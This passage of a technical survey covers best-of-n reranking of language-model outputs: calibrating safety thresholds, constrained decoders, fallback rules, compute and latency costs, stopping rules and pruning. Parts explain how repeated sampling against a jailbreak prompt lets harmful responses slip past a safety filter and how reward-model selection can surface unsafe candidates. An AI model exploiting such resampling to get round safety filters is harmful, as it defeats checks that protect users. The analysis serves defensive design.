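The rule can't recognise the unsafe responses that got through the filter, so they remain among the candidates. It can also do worse than ordinary selection when the reward model favours safe responses. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time at 256 draws, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-n. It is most useful as protection against a reward model that gives its highest scores to unsafe answers.

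### Raising the threshold as n grows

Another option is to demand a higher score when the system has made more attempts. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this to a reward model that can judge whether a response is good enough. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward has no natural zero, so its highest score may belong to the least bad of 32 poor answers. Rho and Lee let raters reject all the responses they see, and fix the score of that option at zero. The probability that a rater chooses response i is then

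e^(rᵢ) / (1 + sum of e^(rⱼ) over all the responses shown)

A positive score means that a rater would more often choose the response than reject it, if those were the only two options.

Even with this scale, a fixed threshold of zero becomes less reliable as n grows. Suppose that on difficult prompts 98% of responses score below zero. The best of 32 will still score above zero 48% of the time, by the same arithmetic as before. To keep the figure at 2%, the threshold for n draws has to be the level t at which

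F(t)ⁿ = F(0)

where F(t) is the share of responses to difficult prompts that score no higher than t. For 32 draws, t is the 99.94th percentile of those scores. In the paper's experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for 4 draws to 0.75 for 32.

That experiment used a very small language model to continue film reviews, and a continuation counted as acceptable if a sentiment classifier rated it positive enough. With a threshold of zero, going from one draw to 32 raised the number of false acceptances (unacceptable responses that pass the reward model's threshold) from 104 to 210. Rho and Lee then drew up to two batches of 16, checking the best response so far against the rising threshold after each batch and stopping if it passed. With this method, false acceptances fell to 63.

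That is a 70% reduction, but much of it came from approving fewer responses. The system approved 1,749 responses before the change and 1,116 after it, and the share of those that were unacceptable fell only by about half, from 12.0% to 5.6%. The system also approved fewer of the acceptable responses, 65.7% compared with 95.4% before. The counts come from a table totaling 2,000 cases, although Rho and Lee describe a test on 1,000 prompts.

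The method classes a prompt as difficult when the reward model accepts fewer than 5% of the responses to it. If the reward model consistently overrates one kind of bad answer, prompts that produce such answers will not count as difficult, and the threshold will not account for them.

### Calibrating the threshold on held-out data

A developer who can collect human judgements can choose the threshold so that a stated risk stays below a limit. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for doing this. The developer measures the loss at each possible threshold on K calibration prompts, where the loss is a number between 0 and B that falls as the threshold becomes stricter. The method then picks the least strict threshold at which

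(K · average loss + B) / (K + 1) ≤ L

where L is the limit. The extra B treats the next prompt as if it had the worst possible loss. With B = 1 and a limit of 10%, the average loss on the calibration prompts must be at most 9.8% for K = 500 and 8.2% for K = 50. The expected loss on a new prompt is then at most L, provided that the new prompt comes from the same population as the calibration prompts.

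*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses this method to divide decisions between a primary model and a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a person. The primary model scores the options for helpfulness, and the system shortlists every option within a margin t of the top score. If only one option is on the list, the system returns it. Otherwise, the guardian picks from the list. A wider margin gives the guardian more influence, and the calibration finds the smallest margin that meets the limit.

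The method was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, with a small primary model and a larger guardian. The primary model alone got 55.9% right and the guardian alone 83.3%. When the combination was allowed to lose at most ten percentage points of accuracy relative to the guardian, it got 76.6% right, 6.7 points below the guardian.

A second test used 3,552 pairs of responses in which the more helpful response was also the less safe one. The average excess harm stayed within every limit tried. However, the guardian picked the safer response by reading the human severity labels in the data, and the same labels determined the result. The test therefore shows that the calibration works when the guardian is always right, but not how well a real safety model would do. Overman and Bayati also say that free-text answers would need specially designed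 losses.

Given the safety hacking results, a calibrated filter may not stay safe once a reranker's reward model chooses among the accepted responses. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* solves this problem by calibrating on the worst accepted response. People rate all the candidates for each calibration prompt, and the loss is the worst rating among the candidates the filter accepts. The method then picks the loosest filter that keeps an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of that loss across prompts below the limit.

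The loss measures the harm from the worst accepted candidate, so no selection rule can do more harm than the calibration allowed for. The guarantee depends on n, because the worst of 64 accepted responses tends to be worse than the worst of 32. A developer who doubles the number of candidates should calibrate again.

The drawbacks are a strict filter and the many human ratings needed for calibration. The experiment calibrated on 6,000 prompts with up to 32 candidates each, using a toxicity classifier in place of human raters, who would have had to provide up to 192,000 ratings. On held-out prompts, toxicity as scored by the classifier stayed below the limits. Systems whose automatic score agreed better with the classifier needed fewer draws to find an acceptable response.

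### What calibration guarantees

Conformal risk control limits the expected loss averaged over both new prompts and possible calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose expected loss exceeds the limit. The main tail method limits the average loss over the worst prompts with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, but its proof holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. Two alternative versions hold for calibration sets of any size, but they are stricter than necessary.

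Neither method guarantees that a particular answer is safe, or that the risk is low for every group of users. Suppose a system meets a limit of 2% unsafe answers overall, and medical questions make up 5% of its prompts. If all the unsafe answers are medical, 40% of medical answers are unsafe. If medical questions then grew to half of the prompts, the overall rate would rise to 20% with the same model and filter. People who try to break a system's safety rules also deliberately change the mix of prompts.

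Developers therefore have to repeat the calibration when their users change. They can also calibrate separately for important types of prompts, such as medical ones, if they have enough human ratings for each.

### Decoders with a safety limit

A developer can also calibrate the weight w in the penalised score instead of setting a threshold for each response. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the RLHF objective and adds a limit on average cost. For a given w, the best solution is the tilted distribution with reward − w · cost in place of the reward. Its average cost never rises as w increases, so a binary search using a small set of prompts can find the lowest w that meets the limit.

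This limit gives only weak protection, because very safe answers to many prompts can offset a harmful answer to one. The calculation also applies to the tilted distribution, but the system returns best-of-n responses, and the two can differ considerably when the size of the reward matters. In tests by Chittepu and colleagues, best-of-n met its limit at the calibrated w, but a developer should still measure its average cost directly at the chosen n.

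They tested the method on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of questions about harmful topics. For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated w was 0.6. When separate Beaver reward and cost models scored the responses, best-of-n with no penalty was very harmful, while raising w to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. But when GPT-4o-mini scored the same responses, changing w barely affected helpfulness or harmlessness.

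Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a 0.73 correlation, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, so it may have been rating general quality on both scales. Another possibility is that the method mostly removed features that cost models of this kind penalize. The selector's cost model was trained on BeaverTails, which comes from the same research group as the Beaver judges. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

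*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a system meant to keep every response within a safety limit. It gives each response a safety budget and subtracts a non-negative cost from it as the text grows. The system writes the response in blocks of tokens, sampling several continuations of each block and keeping the most promising ones. A continuation that uses up the budget gets a very large penalty. In some versions, a small network also predicts whether an unfinished response will stay within budget.

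"Almost surely" means with probability 1. In the theory, going over budget has an infinite penalty, so any policy that does so with positive probability has an infinite expected penalty. If some policy has a finite expected penalty, the best policy must stay within budget with probability 1. But a practical search tries only a limited number of continuations and may not find that policy. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within budget with Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and 100% with the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3.

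These figures come from the same cost model that guided the search. They show that the search usually finds text that the cost model scores as safe, but not how often people would consider that text safe. The theorem has the same limit, because it counts a harmful response as safe if its cost score is low.

The comparison with weighted penalties is more informative because every method had the same cost model. Ji and colleagues report that the weighted versions of best-of-n and other decoders all broke the limit on some prompts and were too cautious with answers that were already safe. Versions of best-of-n and beam search that tracked the budget came closer to InferenceGuard. This fits the drain example, where a single weight has to suit every prompt, while a limit affects only responses that exceed it.

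### When every candidate fails

A hard limit may rule out every candidate. The system can then refuse, give a fixed reply, pass the query to a person or a more cautious model, sample more candidates, or return the least bad of the rejected candidates.

Drawing again after a response fails the safety filter raises the chance of returning a harmful one. Suppose a jailbreak prompt makes the model give harmful responses 95% of the time, and the filter correctly classifies 95% of safe responses and 95% of harmful ones. Then 4.75% of draws are harmful and pass, and another 4.75% are safe and pass. If the system refuses after one failed draw, the user gets a harmful response 4.75% of the time. If it makes up to 16 draws and returns the first that passes, the user gets a harmful response 40% of the time. On such a prompt, repeated failure is a good reason to stop. InferenceGuard instead tries again,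 with a penalty on the tokens it used in the failed attempts.

Measurements that leave out refusals can hide this effect. In the jailbreak example, half of the answers the user receives are harmful whether the system makes one draw or 16. When Wachi and colleagues ran a further test with another filter, ShieldGemma, the unsafe share of answers rose from 12.1% with one draw to 14.8% with 256, while the share of prompts with no accepted candidate fell from 14.2% to 1.3%. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers therefore rose by more, from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

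Refusals can also withhold acceptable responses, which a safety rate alone does not show. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* counts a refusal as having no toxicity, so a system that refused everything would meet any toxicity limit. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the rising threshold prevented 147 false acceptances but rejected an additional 474 acceptable responses, about three for each false acceptance it prevented. Developers should report the refusal rate alongside the safety rate.

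The right fallback depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to ensure quality, returning the least bad candidate, such as a slightly clumsy summary, may be better than returning nothing. But if the threshold is meant to prevent harm, returning the least bad candidate removes the limit on the prompts that needed it. A fixed reply that people have checked in advance is safer for those prompts, and in a medical emergency it can include the number to call. Rho and Lee suggest that a customer-service system should hand the query to a human agent, which works only if one is available.

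## What the extra samples cost and how to draw fewer

All the rules so far start from a set of scored candidates, which takes extra compute to produce. With 16 candidates, the system generates 16 responses, runs the reward model 16 times and discards 15 responses. Any cost model, ensemble or paraphrasing adds more compute.

### The bill for one answer

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, including the earlier conversation, and a typical response has 500. The table counts the tokens that models process for one query. Its last two rows include the tokens for DARC's estimate of disagreement, with seven paraphrases of each candidate.

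| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no reranking | 2,000 | 500 |
| Best-of-16: drawing the candidates | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Best-of-16: scoring them | 10,000 | 0 |
| Paraphrasing each candidate seven times | 8,000 | 56,000 |
| Scoring the paraphrases | 56,000 | 0 |

These figures assume that the candidates share the work of processing the prompt. *Breaking the Reward Barrier* (2026), which covers faster search over branching lines of reasoning, describes savings that also apply to best-of-n. Branches share the work of loading the model's weights. Those that begin with the same text can also reuse the attention states (intermediate results for each token) that the model has already computed for it. Without this reuse, the language model and the reward model would each process the prompt 15 more times, adding 30,000 tokens apiece.

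A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor fetches the model's weights from memory. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that when only a few responses are in progress, memory access limits the speed and part of the processor's computing capacity sits idle. Several responses can share each fetch, so the first few extra candidates add little time on an otherwise idle machine. On a busy server, they take up capacity that other users' requests would have used.

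Scoring is faster than writing because the reward model can process a whole finished response at once. Zou and colleagues found that scoring 16 versions of each candidate instead of 4 raised the added response time from about 1.5% to 3.2%. Those figures leave out the time spent writing the paraphrases, which takes seven times as many new tokens in the table as writing the candidates. A system could score all 16 candidates once and paraphrase only the best four, which would need 28 rewrites instead of 112. But the risk rule could then not select a response that ranked fifth or lower, even if its score was steadier.

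Scoring can also take a lot of computation when the reward model is large. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to score responses from a language model with 3 billion. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count, so each token took over 20 times as much computation to score as to write.

The system pays this bill again for every query, so with enough queries it becomes cheaper to train a better model.

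### Waiting for the slowest candidate

Drawing the candidates in parallel keeps the waiting time well below n times that of a single response, but a larger batch can still take longer. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026) give three reasons in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*. Some responses may have to queue if the server can't generate them all at once. The batch finishes only when its longest response does. Each additional response also slightly slows the others, although this effect is negligible when the server is already handling many more.

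The second effect alone can be large. If response lengths are spread evenly between 200 and 800 tokens, one response averages 500 tokens, while the longest of 16 averages 765. At 50 tokens per second, the longest takes about 15 seconds on average, compared with 10 for a single response.

The delay also feels longer than this comparison suggests. A chat service normally shows each word as the model writes it, so the user can start reading almost at once. A reranker can't choose a response until it has scored them all, so the user looks at an empty screen for the full 15 seconds. A 12-second deadline would shorten the wait, and about two-thirds of the candidates would finish in time. But it would always discard the longest ones, which may be the most thorough.

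Memory limits how many responses can run in parallel, because the stored attention states grow with the number and length of the responses. Sun and colleagues could fit 120 complete responses on one H100, a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Best-of-480 would need four of these processors, or one running four times as long.

### When to stop drawing

Best-of-n draws all n responses even if the first is excellent. A system that draws one response at a time can stop once it has a good one. In the 1970s, the economist Martin Weitzman worked out the best stopping rule for a puzzle called Pandora's box. Each of several closed boxes holds a prize of unknown value, and opening a box costs a fee. The searcher knows how likely each value is, may open as many boxes as they like and keeps only the best prize.

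For a reranker, each draw is a box, its score is the prize, and the computation is the fee. Suppose the score is a percentile u, so it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each draw costs c in the same units. If the best score so far is z, another draw beats it with probability 1 − z and, when it does, improves on it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − z)²/2. Drawing again is worthwhile only while this exceeds c, so the system should stop once the best score exceeds

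1 − √(2c)

Looking one draw ahead is enough to decide when to stop. Another draw can't lower the best score, so if one more draw isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later.

If c = 1/128, a draw is worth making only if it raises the score by at least 0.78 percentile points on average. The threshold is then the 87.5th percentile. One draw in eight passes it, so the search takes eight draws on average. The accepted score is equally likely to be anywhere between 87.5% and 100%, so it averages 93.75%, or 15/16. Best-of-15 has the same average percentile but always takes 15 draws, so sequential drawing takes 7 fewer on average, a 47% reduction.

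In general, the rule needs an average of (n + 1)/2 draws to match the average percentile of best-of-n. The saving approaches one half as n grows, and Jacobson and colleagues use one half as the upper limit for any method. In the example, 13% of queries would need more than 15 draws to pass the threshold, so a developer would normally limit the number of draws.

This is the rewind-and-repeat rule from the second section, with q = √(2c). So in the example, it produces rare harms at most 8 times as often as the reference model, while the limit for best-of-15 is 15 times.

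However, the user has to wait for one response after another. If each takes 10 seconds, eight take 80 seconds, while best-of-15 finishes in about 15 seconds. Drawing in small batches is a compromise. In the table, the threshold is the same throughout and is checked after each batch.

| Method | Average draws | Average number of batches | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 8.0 | 8.0 | 93.8% |
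| Batches of 4 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 94.2% |
| Batches of 8 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 94.7% |
| Best-of-15 | 15 | 1 | 93.8% |

Batches of four keep most of the saving and cut the number of rounds from eight to 2.4. With a single model and a known score distribution, the best plan uses a fixed batch size and a fixed threshold. The general problem, in which boxes can differ, is much harder. In *Batched Pandora's Box*, Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues (2026) show that most simple rules fail when each batch has a setup cost and a maximum size. They prove that even finding an approximately optimal plan is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also give efficient methods that come within a constant factor of the optimum if the plan may exceed the optimum's setup costs.

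### Learning the scores while drawing

In practice, a score's percentile isn't known in advance, because score distributions vary from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 may be outstanding for one question and mediocre for another. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimate the distribution as they draw samples.

After a minimum number of draws, their method fits a curve to the scores above the median and uses it to estimate the prompt's 99th-percentile score, κ. It then converts each score r into an estimated chance that the user would accept the response:

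acceptance = 2 · e^r / (e^r + e^κ), up to a maximum of 1

The probability that a response is accepted is set to twice the Bradley-Terry probability that a person would prefer it to one scoring κ, capped at 1. A response that reaches κ is therefore certain to be accepted, while one that scores a point lower has a 54% chance. The system then applies Weitzman's rule to these probabilities. Because the fitted curve is uncertain, the system uses an optimistic estimate of what further draws could bring, which makes it less likely to stop too soon after only a few scores.

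Kalayci and colleagues tested this on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 100 from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They used two reward models and four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They scored 960 responses for each combination and replayed them in 100 random orders. The adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than best-of-n to reach the same average acceptance rate, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both methods averaged the same number of draws, the adaptive method's response won more than 54% of comparisons for most of the cost settings, counting each tie as half a win. The reward model's scores were the measure of quality, so these results do not show whether people liked the answers as much.

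BEACON instead models a prompt's scores as a bell curve. It makes three draws to estimate the curve's mean and spread, then checks after each further draw whether the expected improvement from another justifies the extra computation. A precomputed lookup table makes this check fast. The next table compares BEACON with making 32 draws for every query, using the 70-billion-parameter reward model. The mathematics column is an average over problems from MATH and two American competitions, AIME and AMC. The average number of draws is in brackets.

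| Language model | Mathematics: best-of-32 → BEACON | AlpacaEval win rate: best-of-32 → BEACON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.4% → 32.8% (15.8) | 25.0% → 23.5% (14.5) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.2% → 54.0% (6.5) | 36.0% → 33.5% (7.8) |
| Grok-3-Mini | 95.5% → 94.8% (5.0) | 94.0% → 92.8% (4.0) |

Quality fell slightly in every case. If quality follows the average percentile, some loss was unavoidable, because no rule that uses 6.5 draws on average can beat best-of-12 on that measure. Comparing the stopping rule with best-of-12 instead of best-of-32 would therefore show more clearly how much the rule contributes.

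BEACON can still allocate its draws better than the percentile rule, which makes the same average number of draws for every prompt. BEACON uses the scores themselves, so it stops sooner when all the candidates score about the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, only 52% of people would prefer a response that scores 0.1 higher than another, so there is little to gain from finding it.

Another way to adapt n is to divide a fixed number of draws among many prompts. *AdaBoN* (2025) draws a small batch for each prompt, then uses the scores to decide which prompts should get the rest. An earlier method by Damani and colleagues predicts the gains from extra draws with a separate model, which has to be retrained for each new language model or budget. AdaBoN does not need that model. It suits a company that processes thousands of documents overnight. Jacobson and colleagues point out that it does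 not help with a single live query. That query would get the whole remaining budget in a second batch, so it would take twice as long as best-of-n with the same number of draws.

### Counting the delay as a cost

Jacobson and colleagues argue that few online services would accept twice the delay to halve the computation. Their own method allows at most two batches and treats delay as part of the price. If the best percentile in the first batch is u, a second batch of n₂ draws raises it on average by

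n₂/(n₂ + 1) − u + u^(n₂+1)/(n₂ + 1)

Ten more draws would add 3.8 percentile points if u is 90%, but only 0.2 if u is 98%. The system chooses the n₂ with the largest gain after subtracting penalties for the extra draws and the expected delay, and stops if no n₂ gives a net gain. It predicts the delay from how long the first batch took, because a busy server will probably still be busy a few seconds later. A slow first batch therefore makes a second one less likely.

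They tested the method in a simulation, using 960 real scores for each prompt but invented delays. The simulation covered 24 combinations of four language models, three reward models and two sets of 100 prompts. They converted the waiting time into draws and added it to the number of draws. The table shows how much the method reduced this total while matching the average percentile of best-of-40.

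| How delay grows with batch size | One second costs as much as | Saving with a fixed threshold | Saving using the measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay not counted | – | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Not at all | 10 draws | −0.3% | 0.5% |
| Not at all | 100 draws | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Half of it in proportion | 10 draws | −0.5% | 2.6% |
| Half of it in proportion | 100 draws | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| In full proportion | 10 draws | 10.3% | 14.0% |
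| In full proportion | 100 draws | 9.9% | 28.2% |

When extra candidates don't lengthen the wait and time is valuable, plain best-of-n is about as good as the adaptive method. The 28% saving requires a server so full that doubling the batch size doubles the time it takes. The simulation also favored the method, because delays varied enormously from query to query and the first batch's delay predicted the second's exactly. Jacobson and colleagues expect most real servers to lie between these two extremes, where the saving was under 3%.

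Even if we ignore delay, the method saved only 10% of the draws, far less than the sequential limit of 49%. It would have saved 25% with the true percentiles, so having to estimate them explains part of the gap. The rest comes from allowing only two batches.

Jacobson and colleagues also ask whether it is fair to draw fewer samples when the server is busy, since some people then get worse answers just because of when they asked.

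*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a similar problem with methods that decide during generation whether to continue. In its experiments, these methods added substantial delay because they kept the hardware from working in parallel. Before generation begins, the paper's own method, LANBO, predicts how many attempts each prompt needs, so they can all run at once.

### Abandoning weak candidates early

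A system can also save computation by starting many responses and finishing only a few. In 2024, Sun and colleagues introduced one such method, speculative rejection. It assumes that the start of a response gives some indication of how the finished response will score. In their example, a prompt asks how to steal money from someone's bank account. One response opened with a refusal and another with a description of how hackers usually begin. The reward model scored these openings 2.92 and −1.88, and the finished responses 8.19 and −0.50.

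The method uses memory that best-of-n leaves empty early on, while the responses are still short. It starts so many responses that the processor would soon run out of memory if it continued them all. Each time memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the system drops the lowest-scoring ones, a fixed fraction of the total. It then continues the rest and finally returns the finished response with the highest score.

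Suppose memory holds 240,000 tokens and the system drops half of the responses each time it fills. The system can generate the first 50 tokens of 4,800 responses, then continue 2,400 of them to 100 tokens, 1,200 to 200, and so on, until 150 reach 1,600 tokens. This takes a total of 840,000 tokens, compared with 7.7 million for finishing all 4,800.

On AlpacaFarm prompts, with Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to reach the reward that speculative rejection reached with one. The savings were smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, whose shorter answers left less computation to save by stopping early. Part of the advantage may also come from software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient system for their own method but used a standard library function for best-of-n.

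They also asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers with those of best-of-120. Speculative rejection won 66% of the time and best-of-3,840 won 63%, averaged over three language models. But speculative rejection did better with Llama-3-8B (74% to 59%) and worse with Mistral-7B (69% to 76%).

The main risk of speculative rejection is dropping a response that scores poorly early on but would have ended well. Developers usually train reward models on complete responses, and how well early scores predict final ones varies from prompt to prompt. In one set of 1,000 responses, dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner after 256 tokens would have saved about 85% of the tokens and kept the winner. But a system can't know that cut-off until it has finished every response. Speculative rejection also lets developers apply as much selection pressure as best-of-n with thousands of draws,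 using far less compute. If the reward model is flawed, that much pressure may already be past the point where true reward peaks. And the responses that speculative rejection keeps are no longer independent draws from the reference model, so the earlier formulas for best-of-n don't directly apply to them.

Later methods measure something different in the partial drafts. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward model. Its method waits until all the drafts differ from one another, generates 20 more tokens of each, and compares the language model's internal states for each draft. It then finishes only the draft that is most often closest to the others. In one example with five drafts, it chose after 38 tokens of a 359-token response. With at least ten drafts, the method cut the memory used for the responses by over 90% and roughly halved the waiting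 time.

Wang and colleagues report quality comparable to or better than ordinary best-of-n on reasoning and open-ended tasks. But like minimum-Bayes-risk selection, their method relies on the typical response being a good one, and what is typical is estimated from the first few dozen tokens. It also leaves only one finished candidate, so a risk budget or safety filter can't be used to choose among several.

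For mathematics, *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) uses reward models that score individual reasoning steps, but applies them before a step is complete so that weak attempts can be dropped early. On three sets of problems, this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and by 1.5 to 4 with a smaller one, without lowering accuracy. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions about noise, the chance of dropping the best attempt shrinks exponentially with the amount of text generated before scoring.

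Some pruning carries no such risk. If a search needs to keep only the best k candidates, *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) drops a candidate as soon as k others have higher scores. Once k candidates have the maximum possible score, it drops all the rest. In best-of-n, where k is 1, the system can therefore return the first candidate with a perfect score, such as a program that passes every test, without waiting for the slower attempts. This shortcut doesn't work with an ordinary reward model, which has no maximum score.

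### What developers have disclosed

Several commercial products use parallel attempts, but companies describe them only briefly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document about the model's abilities and safety, describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as the thinking model run with parallel computation at inference time and lists it as the successor to o3 Pro. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5 Pro as GPT-5.5 with parallel computation. Neither description gives the number of attempts or the cost, or explains whether the system picks one attempt, as a reranker does, or combines several.

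Published scores suggest how much extra samples can help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI paper reveals three GPT-5.6 Pro models breaking with single top-tier strategy*, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro completed 31.5% of the tasks in an OpenAI genomics benchmark, compared with 28.7% for standard Sol. *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), a page by Verdent, which sells a coding tool, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The model solved 77.2% normally and 82.0% with parallel computation. Verdent's own system, using the same model, solved 76.1% with one attempt. With three attempts per problem, a perfect selector would score 81.2%, the share of problems on which at least one attempt succeeded.

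The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives more detail about CodeMonkeys, its system for the same benchmark, which draws ten candidate edits for each problem, each with its own test. The system uses the tests to narrow the ten to three, and a separate run of the model then chooses among those. Each candidate can go through up to eight rounds of revision, so ten candidates may take far more computation than ten single responses.

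The number of attempts affects safety as well as cost. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, but it tests Pro separately where it thinks the parallel setting could change the risks. If the system picks one of several independent attempts, the upper limit on the rate of rare failures depends on the number of attempts, which isn't public, so nobody outside the company can calculate that limit.

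## Reranking compared with changing the weights

A developer can improve a model's answers by reranking, which adds computation to every query, or by fine-tuning the model once. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes fine-tuning as doing the computation for inference during training instead of for every input. Which option is cheaper depends mostly on the number of queries, but the comparison is fair only if both give equally good answers. The two methods also fail in different ways.

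### When training becomes cheaper

Training pays for itself once the number of queries reaches

training cost / extra cost of reranking per query

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that training costs $20,000, generating a response costs $0.002 and scoring one costs $0.0002. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses and scores all 16, which adds $0.0332 to each query. Training is then cheaper after about 600,000 queries.

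| Reranking that training would replace | Extra cost per query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | $0.0068 | 2.9 million queries |
| Best-of-16 | $0.0332 | 600,000 queries |
| Best-of-64 | $0.1388 | 144,000 queries |

The developer should use the row that matches the trained model's quality. A trained model that is only as good as best-of-4 should be compared with best-of-4, and training it breaks even after 2.9 million queries.

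The break-even count also starts again whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. If that happens every three months, training breaks even only if it replaces best-of-16 on about 6,700 queries a day. A system that reranks only a tenth of its queries, such as the medical ones, needs ten times as many queries in total before training is cheaper. The $20,000 training cost should include failed runs and safety tests.

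### Like-for-like comparisons of quality

Early comparisons favoured reranking, including the one in WebGPT, where best-of-64 did better than reinforcement learning against the same reward model.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found the same order in a test on summaries of Reddit posts. They started from a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and compared best-of-100 with DPO and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used one reward model for training and selection and a larger one to score the results. Best-of-100 had the highest win rate and average reward at every temperature they tried. The larger reward model was also a Pythia model, so it may share some of the first one's flaws.

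*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) gives a more recent comparison. Its method, Best-of-Nash, is related to best-of-n but uses a preference model instead of a reward model. A preference model takes two responses to the same prompt and estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. It can therefore represent preferences that no single score can, such as when two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

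The method compares every pair of candidates, which takes 2,016 comparisons for 64 responses. It then finds a mix of candidates that should win at least half the time against any single candidate. This mix is called a Nash equilibrium, and the system returns a random draw from it. In the example with A, B and C, each has a one-third chance of being returned. If one candidate beats all the others, the system always returns that one.

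Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. An AI judge compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset twice, swapping their order the second time. If the two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a draw, worth half a win.

| Dataset | One draw | Best-of-Nash, 64 draws |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% |
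| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On TLDR, the win rate rose with the number of draws until it was close to that of a DPO-trained version of the same model. Hosseini and colleagues describe the two as matching. They compared them only on TLDR because the DPO model had trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, which would have made a comparison on the other datasets unfair. But TLDR puts the DPO model at a disadvantage, because it tests summarization and the model was trained for general helpfulness and following instructions. With 100 prompts, the margin of error is also several percentage points. The result shows that selection can catch up with a fine-tuned model on a task outside that model's training, but not that it would match a model trained for the task.

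Another of their tests is closer to a like-for-like comparison. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on HelpSteer2 with Nash-MD, a reinforcement learning method that uses a preference model. They then applied Best-of-Nash to the original model with the same preference model.

| Method | Win | Draw | Loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one draw | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
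| Fine-tuned with Nash-MD, one draw | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-Nash, 64 draws | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% |

Fine-tuning turned many losses into draws but added hardly any wins. Selection avoided about as many losses and also doubled the wins. However, the fine-tuning used only one configuration and a single pass through the data, so a more thorough attempt might have done better. Selection also used an 8-billion-parameter preference model on every query, while the fine-tuned model used it only in training.

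These results probably hold for ordinary best-of-n too, with somewhat smaller gains. On HelpSteer2 prompts with 128 draws, best-of-n raised the win rate from 47% to 64%, and Best-of-Nash reached 68%. The reward model and the preference model started from the same language model and trained on the same data. A simpler rule, which returns the candidate with the highest average win probability against the others, came within about three points of Best-of-Nash on every dataset. In 74% of the 64-candidate sets that Hosseini and colleagues checked, that candidate beat all the others, so both rules chose it.

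Their theoretical guarantee does not explain these results, because it applies only when the number of draws exceeds one divided by the probability of the model's rarest response. If that probability is one in a billion, the guarantee would require more than a billion draws.

### Distilling best-of-n into the weights

Distillation fine-tunes a model so that one draw from it resembles the output of best-of-n. In the three-answer example from the second section, best-of-4 raised the share of excellent answers from 10% to 34%. A perfectly distilled model would give excellent answers 34% of the time with one draw.

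The simplest approach is to train the model to imitate best-of-n winners. This minimises KL(π_bon ‖ π), where π_bon is the distribution of best-of-n responses and π is the model in training. Because this divergence is an average over best-of-n responses, it heavily penalises missing any of them, and the model tends to spread its probability too widely. Amini and colleagues found that this approach gave a poor balance between reward and distance from the reference model.

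Their own method, variational best-of-n, reverses the divergence and minimises KL(π ‖ π_bon). The average is now over the model's own responses, so it pays for producing anything that best-of-n would rarely return. Using the density from the second section, and assuming no ties, this is the same as maximising

average of log u − KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(n − 1)

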